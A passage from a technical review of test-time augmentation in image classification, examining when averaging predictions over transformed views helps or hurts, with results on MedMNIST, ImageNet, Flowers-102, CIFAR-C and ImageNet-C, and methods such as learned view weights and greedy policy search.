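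- logistic regression, which applies a linear formula to the raw pixels (about 21,000 parameters);
- a small fully connected network, or MLP (about 670,000);
- a small convolutional network (about 95,000);
- ResNet-18 (about 11 million).

The main policy mixed geometric changes (flips, rotations of up to 15° and crops covering at least 80% of the image) with changes of intensity (brightness, contrast and blur). The number of views ranged from 1 to 100, and the original image was not among them. These are the accuracies before and after averaging over 50 views:

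| Model | PathMNIST | DermaMNIST | BloodMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 51.3% → 46.0% | 67.3% → 66.9% | 74.7% → 67.1% |
| MLP | 50.4% → 49.9% | 68.4% → 68.4% | 79.5% → 70.7% |
| Small convolutional network | 88.1% → 59.6% | 75.7% → 73.2% | 94.5% → 79.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 87.0% → 55.4% | 74.2% → 75.8% | 95.7% → 85.7% |

Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 cases, but the pattern is less uniform than that count suggests. On DermaMNIST, the MLP lost 0.1 points, or about two of the 2,005 test images, and ResNet-18 gained 1.6 points, or about 32 images. The table doesn't report the spread over repeated training runs. Most of the drops on PathMNIST and BloodMNIST are far too large for chance to explain.

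Medeiros suggests that the one gain may reflect the natural rotational symmetry of skin images and the model's poor calibration (its confidence did not match its accuracy). But tissue images have no natural orientation either, and ResNet-18 had its largest loss on them.

Accuracy dropped sharply when a single transformed copy replaced the original image, then partly recovered as more views were averaged. For ResNet-18 on PathMNIST, accuracy fell by up to 43 points with one view and by 31.6 with 50. The small convolutional network lost 37.0 points with one view and 28.6 with 50. The paper's main text describes the curves this way, but its abstract states that the damage "worsens with more augmented views", and a section heading calls the decline monotonic. Averaging reduced error relative to a single transformed copy, but not enough to make up for how much worse the copies were than the original.

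Because the one-view result leaves out the original image, it also measures accuracy on transformed images with no other shift, which is what "known on clean inputs" refers to. For ResNet-18 on PathMNIST, that accuracy was about 44%, against 87% on the originals, so anyone who had checked it first would have expected averaging to fail.

Changing the augmentation policy reduced the loss of accuracy but did not eliminate it. With 25 views, ResNet-18 on BloodMNIST scored 90.1% with intensity changes only, 88.1% with geometric changes only and 85.4% with both, compared with 95.7% without augmentation. Averaging probabilities, majority voting and weighting by confidence gave similar results.

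Including the original image in the average helped when there were few transformed copies. With one copy, it cut the small network's loss on PathMNIST from 37.0 to 8.6 points and ResNet-18's loss on BloodMNIST from 21.1 to 2.6. With ten or more copies, the original made up less than a tenth of the average, and most of this benefit disappeared. Giving the original a fixed weight of one half, as Bai and colleagues do, would probably have preserved more of it.

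### Does batch normalization explain the losses?

Medeiros attributes the losses mainly to *batch normalization*, in which network layers normalize their signals using stored means and variances. If transformed images produce signals with different means and variances, the mismatch spreads through the later layers. The largest losses were in the two convolutional models, which both use batch normalization and had been trained only on unaugmented images.

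One experiment supports this explanation. Medeiros re-estimated the stored values from the transformed test images, a simple form of test-time adaptation. For ResNet-18 on BloodMNIST with ten views, the loss was 9.2 points with transformed copies alone, 7.2 with the original added, and 1.3 with the values also re-estimated.

But on PathMNIST, where the losses were largest, re-estimation made accuracy worse. Medeiros suggests that the transformed tissue images were too far from the training data for the new values to be reliable. This in effect concedes that something else was wrong with the images.

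A bigger problem for the explanation is that models without batch normalization also lost accuracy. On BloodMNIST, logistic regression lost 7.7 points and the MLP lost 8.8, compared with 10.0 for ResNet-18. Logistic regression started from a lower accuracy, so it lost almost the same share of its starting accuracy (10.3%) as ResNet-18 (10.4%).

Flips are also unlikely to cause much of a mismatch on tissue, because mirroring leaves the statistics of a tissue collection roughly unchanged. The rotations and crops are more likely causes. Rotating an image by 15° or enlarging a crop to full size requires interpolating between pixels, which can blur away fine texture in a 28-pixel image. Medeiros lists low resolution and the loss of fine detail as contributing causes, but the geometric policy combines flips with rotations and crops, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Chen and colleagues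 gained accuracy on tissue using only exact flips and quarter turns.

The study also lacks a control model trained and tested with the same transformations. If averaging helped such a model, the original losses would likely have come from unfamiliarity with the transformations. If averaging still hurt, the transformed views would probably lack information needed for correct predictions.

Moshkov, Mathe and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison in *Test-time augmentation for deep learning-based cell segmentation on microscopy images*, but their task was to mark which pixels belong to cell nuclei. They trained one U-Net network with flips and quarter turns and another without, then averaged each network's predictions over those transformations. The published scores contained errors, so in *Author Correction* (2021) they replaced the figure covering both networks and reported a gain on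 tissue images at "almost all" stages of training. Averaging therefore does not necessarily fail when a transformation was absent from training. The evidence is limited, because the network trained without augmentation used a single split of the data, and the images, cropped to 512 pixels a side, were far more detailed than MedMNIST's.

The MedMNIST study is weak evidence on its own. It has one author, all its experiments took about an hour on one graphics card, and its code is in a repository named AI-Scientist-v3, which suggests that an automated research system may have played a part. The drop at one view is large and easy to check, but the proposed cause is much less certain.

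### Similar transformations count too

Training can teach a model to handle more than the transformations listed in its training policy. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different augmentations and tested them on images with motion blur, which none of them had trained on. Networks trained with geometric changes did much better than one trained on clean images, while networks trained with colour changes did not. The training scheme overlaid several transformed copies of an image, and a few slightly shifted copies overlaid this way look like motion blur.

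To measure this kind of similarity, they described each transformation by its average effect on a network's features. If *h*(*x*) is the list of numbers in the last hidden layer of a network for image *x*, a transformation *t* has the position

$$\phi(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(t(x))-h(x)\big].$$

The distance from a set *A* of training augmentations to a type of corruption *C* is then the distance from the average corruption to the *nearest* augmentation:

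$$d(A,C)=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert \phi(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\in C}[\phi(c)]\big\rVert .$$

They use the nearest augmentation rather than the average of all of them because networks learn well from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels), the error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise.

Mintun and colleagues trained a network on each of the 512 combinations of nine basic transformations and tested it on the 15 main corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Networks trained on transformations closer to a corruption usually made fewer mistakes on it. The rank correlation between this distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, reaching 0.90 for impulse noise, but it was only 0.27 for brightness, 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.35 for pixelation.

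They then looked for corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C and built a new test set from the ten types that differed most, adjusted so that a network with standard training would find both sets about equally hard. Methods that had looked robust lost part of their advantage, as the error rates show:

| Training augmentation | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
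| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |

Patch Gaussian's advantage over standard training shrank from 8.8 points to 1.1. The advantage of AugMix, which uses a wider range of transformations, shrank less, from 8.9 points to 5.3.

An augmentation that resembles a corruption may not help if the data shifts in a different way. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, compared 19 methods by training more than 85,000 models. They found that hand-designed training augmentation helps when it imitates an attribute that varies in the data. Random colour changes were essential on two datasets of simple synthetic objects but reduced accuracy on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals.

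Both studies concern augmentation during training, so they don't measure the benefit of averaging at test time, but they help explain what a model can handle. A view of a corrupted image has been changed twice, first by the corruption and then by the transformation, and the model's ability to handle it depends on whether the result resembles something from training. In principle, one could choose views by applying Mintun and colleagues' distance to the combined change, though its weak results for brightness raise doubts about using it for a shift in lighting.

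Their appendix also gives some indirect support to Medeiros. In a network trained with CIFAR-10's default augmentation, they changed only the batch-normalization values to fit each set of augmented images. The error still correlated with distance, though less strongly than when they trained on the augmentations. Part of what a network gains from augmentation may therefore come from those values, even if they can't account for the MedMNIST losses as a whole.

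### From clean images to shifted ones

Accuracy on transformed clean images predicted the MedMNIST results well, and developers can measure it before deployment. But the only shift in those test images came from the views, so the results don't establish whether the same check works for shifted inputs.

Molchanov and colleagues found that averaging ResNet-50's predictions over 20 random crops and flips raised accuracy on clean ImageNet from 79.21% to 80.63%, but also raised mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 0.687 to 0.701. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because ImageNet-C images are already cropped, so cropping them again discards more of the picture. Still, a developer who relied on the clean result would have chosen a policy that made the model slightly worse on corrupted images.

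Their own method, *greedy policy search*, chooses views more carefully. It starts with an empty policy and repeatedly adds the candidate transformation that most improves the averaged prediction on labelled clean images. With the same ResNet-50 and 20 views, the chosen policy raised clean accuracy to 80.93% and lowered the corruption error to 0.673. Clean performance evidently helps predict performance under shift, but does not fully determine it.

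Miao and colleagues compared augmentation during training with augmentation at both training and test time, under a real change of lighting. They trained a classifier to recognise 68 samples of raw food photographed in one kind of daylight and tested it on photographs taken under all 46 lighting conditions in the dataset. Without augmentation, accuracy was 72.87%. Random colour changes during training raised it to 79.99%, and using them at test time as well raised it to 80.55%, so nearly all the improvement came from augmentation during training.

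This experiment doesn't include a model trained without colour changes but tested with them, so it can't show whether the extra 0.56 points depended on the training. Moshkov and colleagues trained a version without augmentation, but they did not deliberately introduce a shift between training and test images. A direct test of the "known from training" reading would need all four combinations of training and test augmentation, on shifted data.

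The last reading is accuracy on views of the shifted inputs themselves. It is the best predictor of the three, but this is partly trivial, because if the model is right on most views of an input, the combined prediction will usually be right too.

The reading can be tested by measuring it on one set of inputs and predicting the result on another. Suppose a hospital labels 200 scans from a new machine and runs the model on each original and on 11 views of it. The model gets 110 originals right and 90 wrong. It is right on most views for 24 of the 90 scans it got wrong, and wrong on most views for 9 of the 110 it got right. Majority voting over the views should therefore correct 24 errors and introduce 9, a net gain of 15 scans, or 7.5 percentage points. If a second batch of scans showed no gain, the prediction would have failed, subject to sampling error of several points with batches of this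 size.

This requires labels from the new machine. Agreement between views can't replace them, because views can also agree on a wrong answer. A hospital with 200 labelled scans could measure whether averaging helps without any theory of what the model knows. A record of each view's prediction is still useful, because it shows which transformations correct errors and which introduce them. It also identifies the other 66 scans the model got wrong, on which most views were wrong too. Drawing more views from the same policy is unlikely to correct many of those.

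## When transformed copies lose the evidence for the label

A corner crop of a rose usually still shows petals, whose texture helps distinguish it from other flowers of the same colour. A corner crop of a bougainvillea can leave out the small white parts at its centre, one of the clearest signs of what it is. The same crop can therefore improve predictions for one class and worsen them for another, even when the photographs closely resemble the training data. Shanmugam and colleagues, who studied both flowers, call this *class-dependent invariance*.

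### Corrections and new errors

The experiments used four networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 and InceptionV3) and two datasets, ImageNet and Flowers-102, which contains photographs of 102 kinds of flower. All four networks had been trained on ImageNet with random crops and mirror images. Only their last layer was retrained for Flowers-102.

Besides the standard policy of 30 flips, crops and enlargements, they used a policy of 128 views. Eight of these views come from on-or-off transformations, and the other 120 come from twelve adjustable ones, such as shearing and brightness changes, at ten strengths each. They did not combine these transformations because there are trillions of possible combinations.

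Accuracy reflects only the difference between the predictions that averaging corrected and those that it spoiled:

$$\text{change in accuracy}=\text{share corrected}-\text{share newly wrong}.$$

Averaging nearly always raised accuracy, even though a little over a third of the predicted labels it changed for ResNet-18 on ImageNet became wrong. With the standard policy, that model's accuracy rose by 1.65 percentage points, from 69.37% to 71.02%. If that third counts only switches between right and wrong, averaging must have corrected more than 3.3% of the 50,000 images and introduced errors on more than 1.65%, or over 800 images.

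Averaging over several copies may be why corrections usually outnumber new errors. *Improved Text Classification via Test-Time Augmentation* (Lu, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that labels online comments as toxic or not, averaging its prediction on each comment with its predictions on slightly reworded copies. New errors generally outnumbered corrections with one copy, but with four copies made by the same kind of edit, corrections outnumbered new errors for all nine kinds of word edit, and accuracy rose by 0.6 to 0.9 points from 92.3%.

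The model's predictions for different copies also agreed more often on the comments that averaging corrected (an overlap of 0.51) than on those it made wrong (0.23). Corrections tend to be supported by several copies, while a new error more often comes from one bad copy that the others can outweigh. Crops of a bougainvillea don't fit this pattern, because several of them can cut out the same white centre and lead the model to the same wrong flower.

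### Which predictions changed

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even if it shows several things. Many of the changed predictions that Shanmugam and colleagues examined involved an object and one of its parts, or two objects side by side. For example, averaging changed a correct "palace" to "dome", and other images contained both a piano and a trombone, or a hook and a cleaver. Crops favour whichever object is smaller or further from the centre.

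If the annotators had labelled the palace photograph "dome", the same change would have counted as a correction. Some of the new errors are therefore disagreements about which visible object to name, and the image may still contain good evidence for both answers.

Other changes involved classes that look alike. Size is one way to tell a leatherback turtle from a terrapin, so enlarging the image makes the two easier to confuse. Enlarging an image of an Egyptian cat changed the prediction to tabby, apparently because the network then relied more on the cat's fur. These explanations are plausible, but they come from looking at individual images. An enlargement of 4% or 10% is also small compared with the difference in size between the two turtles.

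In Flowers-102, averaging corrected predictions for roses most often and harmed predictions for bougainvilleas most. The networks had mistaken roses for flowers of a similar colour, such as cyclamens, or a similar shape, such as canna lilies. Crops kept the petal texture that distinguishes roses from these flowers. Crops of bougainvilleas, however, could exclude the flower's white centre or consist largely of background.

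Averaging can help with one class but not with another that is equally hard. ResNet-50 was equally accurate on primulas and sword lilies, but averaging improved accuracy only on the primulas. Shanmugam and colleagues suggest that photographs of sword lilies vary more in texture, scale and colour than flips and crops can account for, though this comparison covers only two classes.

Augmentation during training also affects classes unevenly. In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021), training networks on random, resized crops instead of a fixed central crop lowered accuracy on an average of 12.3% of ImageNet classes. "Palace" lost accuracy in all 25 comparisons, by 4.4 points on average, and "cassette player" lost 22 points. The paper found no pattern in the affected classes, but *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) later found that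 they are often ambiguous, tend to appear together in photographs or differ only in fine details. These traits closely match the cases above.

*A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (2024) varied the crop size on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found that the best size also differs between classes. The networks did worse on some classes even though they had trained on the crops with correct labels. Training on crops evidently doesn't help much when the crop has lost the relevant detail.

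### Learning how much each view should count

If some views are misleading, a weighted average can give them less influence. Let *z*ₘ,꜀ be the logit for class *c* on view *m*. The method of Shanmugam and colleagues gives class *c* the combined score

$$g_c(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta_{m,c}\,z_{m,c},\qquad \theta_{m,c}\ge 0 .$$

The simpler version learns one weight per view, so θₘ,꜀ is the same for every class. The fuller version learns a separate weight for each combination of view and class. Both learn their weights by minimising cross-entropy on labelled images, without changing the classifier.

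An invented example shows why one weight per view may not be enough. Each row gives the logits for one candidate class. The last column combines the logits, with weights of 0.45 for each of the first two views and 0.10 for the corner crop.

| Photograph and candidate class | Whole flower | Centre crop | Corner crop | Equal weights | Less weight on corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bougainvillea: "bougainvillea" | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 2.03 | 2.57 |
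| Bougainvillea: "mallow" | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.33 | 2.03 |
| Rose: "rose" | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.53 | 2.23 |
| Rose: "cyclamen" | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.35 |

Averaging with equal weights corrects the prediction for the rose image but introduces an error on the bougainvillea image. Giving the corner crop less weight for every class fixes the bougainvillea error, but the rose is then misclassified. Per-class weights can classify both images correctly by reducing the corner crop's weight only in the score for "bougainvillea". That score is then 2.57, higher than mallow's 2.33, and the rose image's scores stay at 2.53 and 2.00. The weights are assigned to each candidate class because the true class is unknown at test time.

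The drawback of per-class weights is that there are so many of them. With 30 views, there are 3,060 for Flowers-102 and 30,000 for ImageNet. Shanmugam and colleagues had only 25 labelled images per ImageNet class for learning the weights and choosing between the per-class version and the version with one weight per view. The selected version generally had per-class weights for Flowers-102 and one weight per view for ImageNet.

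These are some of the accuracies:

| Dataset and network | Views | Original | Plain average | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102, MobileNetV2 | 30 | 90.28% | 90.47% | 92.62% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 30 | 69.37% | 71.02% | 71.06% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 128 | 69.62% | 70.11% | 70.89% |
| CIFAR-100, 7-layer network | 128 | 74.37% | 73.41% | 73.18% |

With 30 views, learned weights beat the plain average by a mean of about 1.0 point across the four networks on Flowers-102, but made no difference overall on ImageNet. With 128 views on ImageNet, they beat the plain average by 0.5 points. But they improved on the original predictions by only 1.25 points, compared with 1.72 points for a plain average of the 30 standard views. On ImageNet, the weights mostly reduced the harm from a poorer set of views.

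Labelled data do not always produce good weights. On CIFAR-100, plain averaging over 128 views lowered accuracy, and the learned weights lowered it slightly more.

The weights also show which views were unhelpful. On ImageNet, the views enlarged by 10% had zero weight for all four networks, which fits the explanation of the turtle and cat errors. With the larger policy, ResNet-50 used only 37 of the 128 views on ImageNet and 20 on Flowers-102. A user can skip the rest and save most of the computation.

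### Training examples and unfamiliar transformations

Shanmugam and colleagues report that the gain from test-time augmentation rises with the number of training examples per class (*r* = 0.95, *p* = 0.04). They attribute this to a network needing many examples to learn an invariance before averaging can make use of it.

The evidence for this is thin. It comes from four datasets (the three in the table and STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes), and the *p*-value is about what four data points would give. With so few points, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.1 to almost 1. The datasets also differ in other ways. Plain averaging over 30 views gained 1.7 points on ImageNet and 0.4 on Flowers-102, but the ImageNet networks had about three times as many errors to correct. The gains were 6% of the errors on ImageNet and 4% on Flowers-102.

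The correlation is also hard to reconcile with an experiment in the earlier version of the paper, where adding training images to Flowers-102 nearly eliminated the gain. That experiment is better evidence about the effect of more data because it varied the amount of data while keeping the task and type of network the same. The two results could both hold if test-time augmentation helps most when a network has partly learned an invariance, but neither experiment tests this.

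Test-time augmentation may also help when it uses transformations that were absent from training. The networks had been trained only with flips and crops, yet with the 128-view policy the learned weights beat the original predictions in nine of ten comparisons. Blur and translation consistently received high weights. The policy also contained crops, so this result doesn't show how much the unfamiliar views contributed. Lu and colleagues provide clearer evidence, because their text model was trained without any augmentation and still improved with test-time augmentation.

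### When the weights meet a shift

Learning the weights requires labelled images, which Shanmugam and colleagues assume represent the test domain. In their experiments, they used 40% of each test set to learn the weights, 10% to choose between the two versions and 50% for the final test, so they did not test the learned weights under a distribution shift.

A shift can change which views are useful. Suppose a new camera photographs flowers from further away. Enlarging each image would bring the flower back to its usual size, but weights learned on the old photographs may give the enlarged views no influence. Relearning the weights requires labelled photographs from the new camera. Two hundred might be enough to estimate 30 weights, but are unlikely to be enough for 3,060.

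Weights learned on unshifted data can still be useful under shift. In *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction*, Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues (2025) learned weights on ordinary ImageNet images, then tested a ResNet-50 on four kinds of corruption from ImageNet-C. Conformal prediction outputs a set of classes that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, so smaller sets are more informative. On the corrupted images, the weighted average made the sets 14% smaller on average, and they contained the true class just as often.

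Sets can become smaller without more predictions being correct. In an analysis of why the sets shrink, averaging had corrected the top prediction for only 3% of the images whose sets became smaller. More often, the true class moved up from far down the list, for example from 200th place to 100th. On a dataset of bird species, there was no consistent benefit, possibly because there were too few labelled images.

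Blur received a high learned weight in the first study and zero in the second, although both used ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The studies used different policies, and a view can lose its weight simply because another view supplies the same information. A learned weight is therefore weak evidence of whether a transformation is useful in general.

### Why the two counts matter under a shift

A distribution shift can make test-time augmentation look better even if the views are no more reliable. Let *a* be the accuracy on the original inputs, *r* the share of wrong predictions that averaging corrects and *s* the share of right predictions that it spoils. Then

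$$\text{change in accuracy}=(1-a)\,r-a\,s .$$

Suppose averaging corrects 10% of wrong predictions and spoils 2% of right ones. If the model starts at 90% accuracy, averaging lowers its accuracy by 0.8 points. If a shift has already reduced accuracy to 50%, the same rates produce a gain of 4 points, because there are more errors to correct and fewer right answers to spoil. The shift will probably change the rates too, and measuring how requires counting corrected and spoiled predictions separately.

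Few studies seem to count how many errors test-time augmentation corrects and how many it introduces under a distribution shift. The conformal prediction study measured set sizes. Lu and colleagues counted corrections and new errors on a dataset from WILDS, a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, but they pooled all the comments instead of separating the groups that make the dataset a test of shift. Medeiros reports only net accuracy, which at least gives a lower bound on new errors. ResNet-18 lost 31.6 points on tissue images, so averaging turned at least 31.6% of all predictions from right to wrong.

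Some indirect evidence suggests that augmentation can favour certain classes under a shift. *Panda* (2025) summed the absolute differences between the class frequencies that an image classifier predicted on CIFAR-10-C and the true frequencies. Methods using ordinary augmentation reduced this total for 4 types of corruption and increased it for the other 11. The total doesn't measure how many individual predictions became right or wrong.

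For test-time adaptation, researchers do count new errors separately. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) use the *negative flip rate*, the share of inputs that the original model got right and the adapted model gets wrong. They ran the adaptation method CoTTA through the ImageNet-C test sequence 20 times. CoTTA averaged 52.8% accuracy, against 18.0% for the unadapted model, and beat every other method tested in that setting. But its negative flip rate rose with each repetition, which the average accuracy did not show.

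## Noise, blur and other image corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C by damaging all 50,000 ImageNet validation images by computer. Its 15 corruptions, at five strengths each, give 3.75 million images and fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
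- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

They varied the corruptions between images where they could, so each foggy picture has its own fog. They ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because a network trained on them will look more robust than it is. Training with ordinary crops and mirror images is allowed. For tuning, they provide four extra corruptions, including speckle noise and spattered mud.

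### Reading an mCE score

Mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, the 2012 network of Krizhevsky and colleagues. A standard ResNet-50 makes 57% as many errors as AlexNet on the brightness images and 89% as many on the frosted-glass images. Its mCE is 76.7, the average of these percentages across all 15 corruption types. One point of mCE is less than one percentage point of error, because AlexNet classifies some of the corrupted images correctly.

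A model can lower its mCE just by being more accurate in general. ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of clean images and AlexNet 43.5%, so ResNet-50 starts with an advantage. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a *relative* mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error first. ResNet-50's relative mCE is 105.0, so corruption adds slightly more errors to it than to AlexNet.

Small differences between papers may also mean little, since researchers have used slightly different versions of the images, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) points out.

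### Opposite results on two benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues measured plain averaging as a baseline for MEMO, their method of updating the weights. They made the views with AugMix, which overlays randomly distorted copies of an image and leaves out distortions that resemble the benchmark corruptions. For the CIFAR test sets they used a ResNet-26 and 32 views per image:

| Test set | Error, single prediction | Error, averaged | Share of errors removed |
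|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.2% | 7.3% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 18.4% | 14.8% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 22.5% | 19.9% | 12% |

The new photographs in CIFAR-10.1 doubled the network's error, but averaging still removed about a fifth of the errors. On corrupted images it removed only 12%. Much of that gain was not specific to corruption, because averaging also lowered the error on clean images by 1.9 points. The gap between corrupted and clean error shrank only from 13.3 to 12.6 points.

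On ImageNet-C, averaging over 64 AugMix views made all four networks worse:

| Network | mCE, single prediction | mCE, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.7 | 77.9 |
| ResNet-50, moment exchange and CutMix | 74.8 | 75.7 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| RVT*-small | 49.4 | 53.0 |

Moment exchange combines features of different training images, CutMix combines patches of them, and DeepAugment distorts training images with image-to-image networks. RVT*-small is a vision transformer designed for robustness.

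The network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had seen the same kind of views in training as at test time, but averaging over them still hurt its performance. This is further evidence that training on a transformation does not make it a good view. Performance fell most for RVT*-small, the most robust of the four networks. This may be because a robust model has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil, but four networks are too few to establish a pattern.

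The same averaging lowered the error of all four networks on ImageNet-R, so the views can help with ImageNet classes. But averaging took about 0.77 seconds per image with the standard ResNet-50, roughly 30 times as long as a method without extra views.

### Why noise and blur differ

Zhang and colleagues list the CIFAR-10-C errors separately for each corruption and strength. Averaged over the five strengths, they come to:

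| Corruption | Single prediction | Averaged | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 30.6% | 24.5% | −6.1 |
| JPEG compression | 22.7% | 17.3% | −5.4 |
| Shot noise | 30.8% | 25.8% | −5.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 36.6% | 31.7% | −5.0 |
| Frosted glass | 42.0% | 38.3% | −3.7 |
| Frost | 22.7% | 19.3% | −3.4 |
| Snow | 20.2% | 17.1% | −3.2 |
| Fog | 15.1% | 12.4% | −2.7 |
| Pixelation | 23.5% | 20.9% | −2.6 |
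| Elastic distortion | 17.1% | 15.1% | −2.0 |
| Brightness | 11.0% | 9.0% | −2.0 |
| Contrast | 16.3% | 16.0% | −0.3 |
| Defocus blur | 13.9% | 14.2% | +0.3 |
| Motion blur | 18.3% | 18.8% | +0.5 |
| Zoom blur | 17.2% | 17.9% | +0.7 |

Averaging removed 24% of the errors on JPEG-compressed images, a larger share than on clean images. It added errors for three of the four blur types, mostly at the higher strengths.

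The way AugMix works may explain this. When it overlays slightly shifted copies of a noisy picture, the specks land in different places and partly cancel, so the resulting view can be cleaner than the original. Overlaying shifted copies of a blurred picture blurs it further. Overlaying also tends to flatten contrast, which would hurt on pictures that already lack it. Frosted glass is the exception among the blurs, perhaps because it scrambles neighbouring pixels and so behaves partly like noise. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits most of the table.

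A small model from *Panda* shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose there are two classes and the network's decision depends on the sign of one number. That number is the sum of a class part with variance 1, whose sign is the correct answer, and a corruption part with variance *s*². If both parts are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the accuracy is

$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\frac1s .$$

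With *s* = 2, the network is right 65% of the time. The model extends to averaging if we assume that the views share the class part and that their corruption parts have correlation ρ. Averaging unlimited views then reduces the corruption variance from *s*² to ρ*s*². Accuracy rises to 77% if ρ is 0.2, but only to 66% if ρ is 0.8, and it stays at 65% if the corruption part is identical in every view. Noise that partly cancels across views is like the case with low ρ, and blur that survives in every view is like the case with high ρ.

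### Greedy policy search

Zhang and colleagues drew their views at random, whereas Molchanov and colleagues chose theirs by greedy policy search on labelled clean images. The full procedure is:

1. Draw about 1,000 candidates, each a short chain of transformations with fixed strengths. For CIFAR, the pool has 500 chains from a strong range, 500 from a weaker one, 100 that barely change the image and one that leaves it alone.
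2. Run the trained network on every validation image under every candidate, and store the predicted probabilities.
3. Add the candidate that gives the best averaged predictions, and repeat until the policy has the desired number of views. The search can pick a candidate more than once, which gives it more weight.

The network runs only in step 2, so the search itself just averages stored numbers. If *P* is the averaged prediction after *t* − 1 choices and *q* is a candidate's prediction, the new average is

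$$\frac{t-1}{t}\,P+\frac1t\,q .$$

The search therefore favours candidates that correct the current average, even if they are not especially accurate alone.

"Best" in step 3 means the highest *calibrated log-likelihood*. The ordinary log-likelihood is the mean logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. It penalises a policy for having the wrong level of confidence, which is easy to fix afterwards. The calibrated version fixes it first, by dividing the logits by a number τ, called the temperature, chosen to make the log-likelihood as high as possible:

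$$\text{cLL}=\max_{\tau>0}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\log \bar p_i}{\tau}\right)_{y_i}.$$

Here *p̄*ᵢ is the list of averaged class probabilities for image *i*, and *y*ᵢ is its true class.

For example, suppose there are two classes. Predictions under policy A are 90% accurate but always have 60% confidence, while those under policy B are 80% accurate and always have 80% confidence. The ordinary log-likelihood is −0.55 for A and −0.50 for B, so B looks better. After rescaling, A's confidence becomes 90% and its score rises to −0.33. B's score stays at −0.50 because its confidence already matched its accuracy.

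A would also score higher on plain accuracy, but Molchanov and colleagues found accuracy too noisy to guide the search. On CIFAR-100, policies chosen by accuracy were 0.5 to 1.0 points less accurate on test images than policies chosen by calibrated log-likelihood. Policies chosen by ordinary log-likelihood were within about 0.3 points of those chosen by the calibrated version.

### The learned policies on corrupted images

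Molchanov and colleagues then applied the policies to corrupted images without changing them. These are the average error rates on the CIFAR benchmarks with 100 views. For RandAugment, they tuned the maximum strength on clean images:

| Test set and network | Single prediction | Crops and flips | RandAugment, tuned | Greedy policy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, PreResNet-110 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 9.8% | 9.4% |
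| CIFAR-10-C, VGG16 | 11.7% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10-C, WideResNet | 8.0% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100-C, PreResNet-110 | 35.3% | 33.5% | 33.3% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C, VGG16 | 36.8% | 33.0% | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C, WideResNet | 30.8% | 28.9% | 26.4% | 26.6% |

Every policy reduced every network's errors, and the learned policy kept most of its benefit on corrupted images. Depending on the network, the learned policy removed 10–18% of the errors on clean CIFAR-100 images and 10–16% on corrupted ones. Crops and flips removed 8–15% on clean images but only 5–10% on corrupted ones.

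The search accounts for only part of the improvement over crops and flips. On CIFAR-100-C, tuned RandAugment did about as well as greedy policy search for VGG16 and slightly better for WideResNet, so for these two networks most of the improvement came from stronger and more varied distortions. Choosing the views mattered more when there were few of them. With five views, VGG16's error on CIFAR-100-C was 33.1% with greedy policy search, 34.0% with crops and flips, and 34.7% with tuned RandAugment.

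Molchanov and colleagues found that extreme distortions of already corrupted images work better than mild crops and flips, a result they call "somewhat counter-intuitive". Changes in brightness, contrast or sharpness may sometimes undo part of the damage. Strong distortions may also make the errors on different views less alike, so more of them average out. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they used weight updates instead of plain averaging. Replacing AugMix with crops and flips barely changed their error on clean CIFAR-10, but raised it from 19.6% to 20.2% on CIFAR-10-C.

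The networks in the table were all trained on strong distortions, which probably also helped. For ordinary networks, trained only with crops and flips, the search chose transformations about half as strong. Molchanov and colleagues don't report how these milder policies perform on corrupted images, so it is unclear whether the finding holds for ordinary networks.

On ImageNet-C, the learned policy needed enough views. Their ResNet-50 had an mCE of 68.7 with a single prediction, and averaging changed it to:

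| Number of views | Random crops and flips | Greedy policy search |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.3 | 69.9 |
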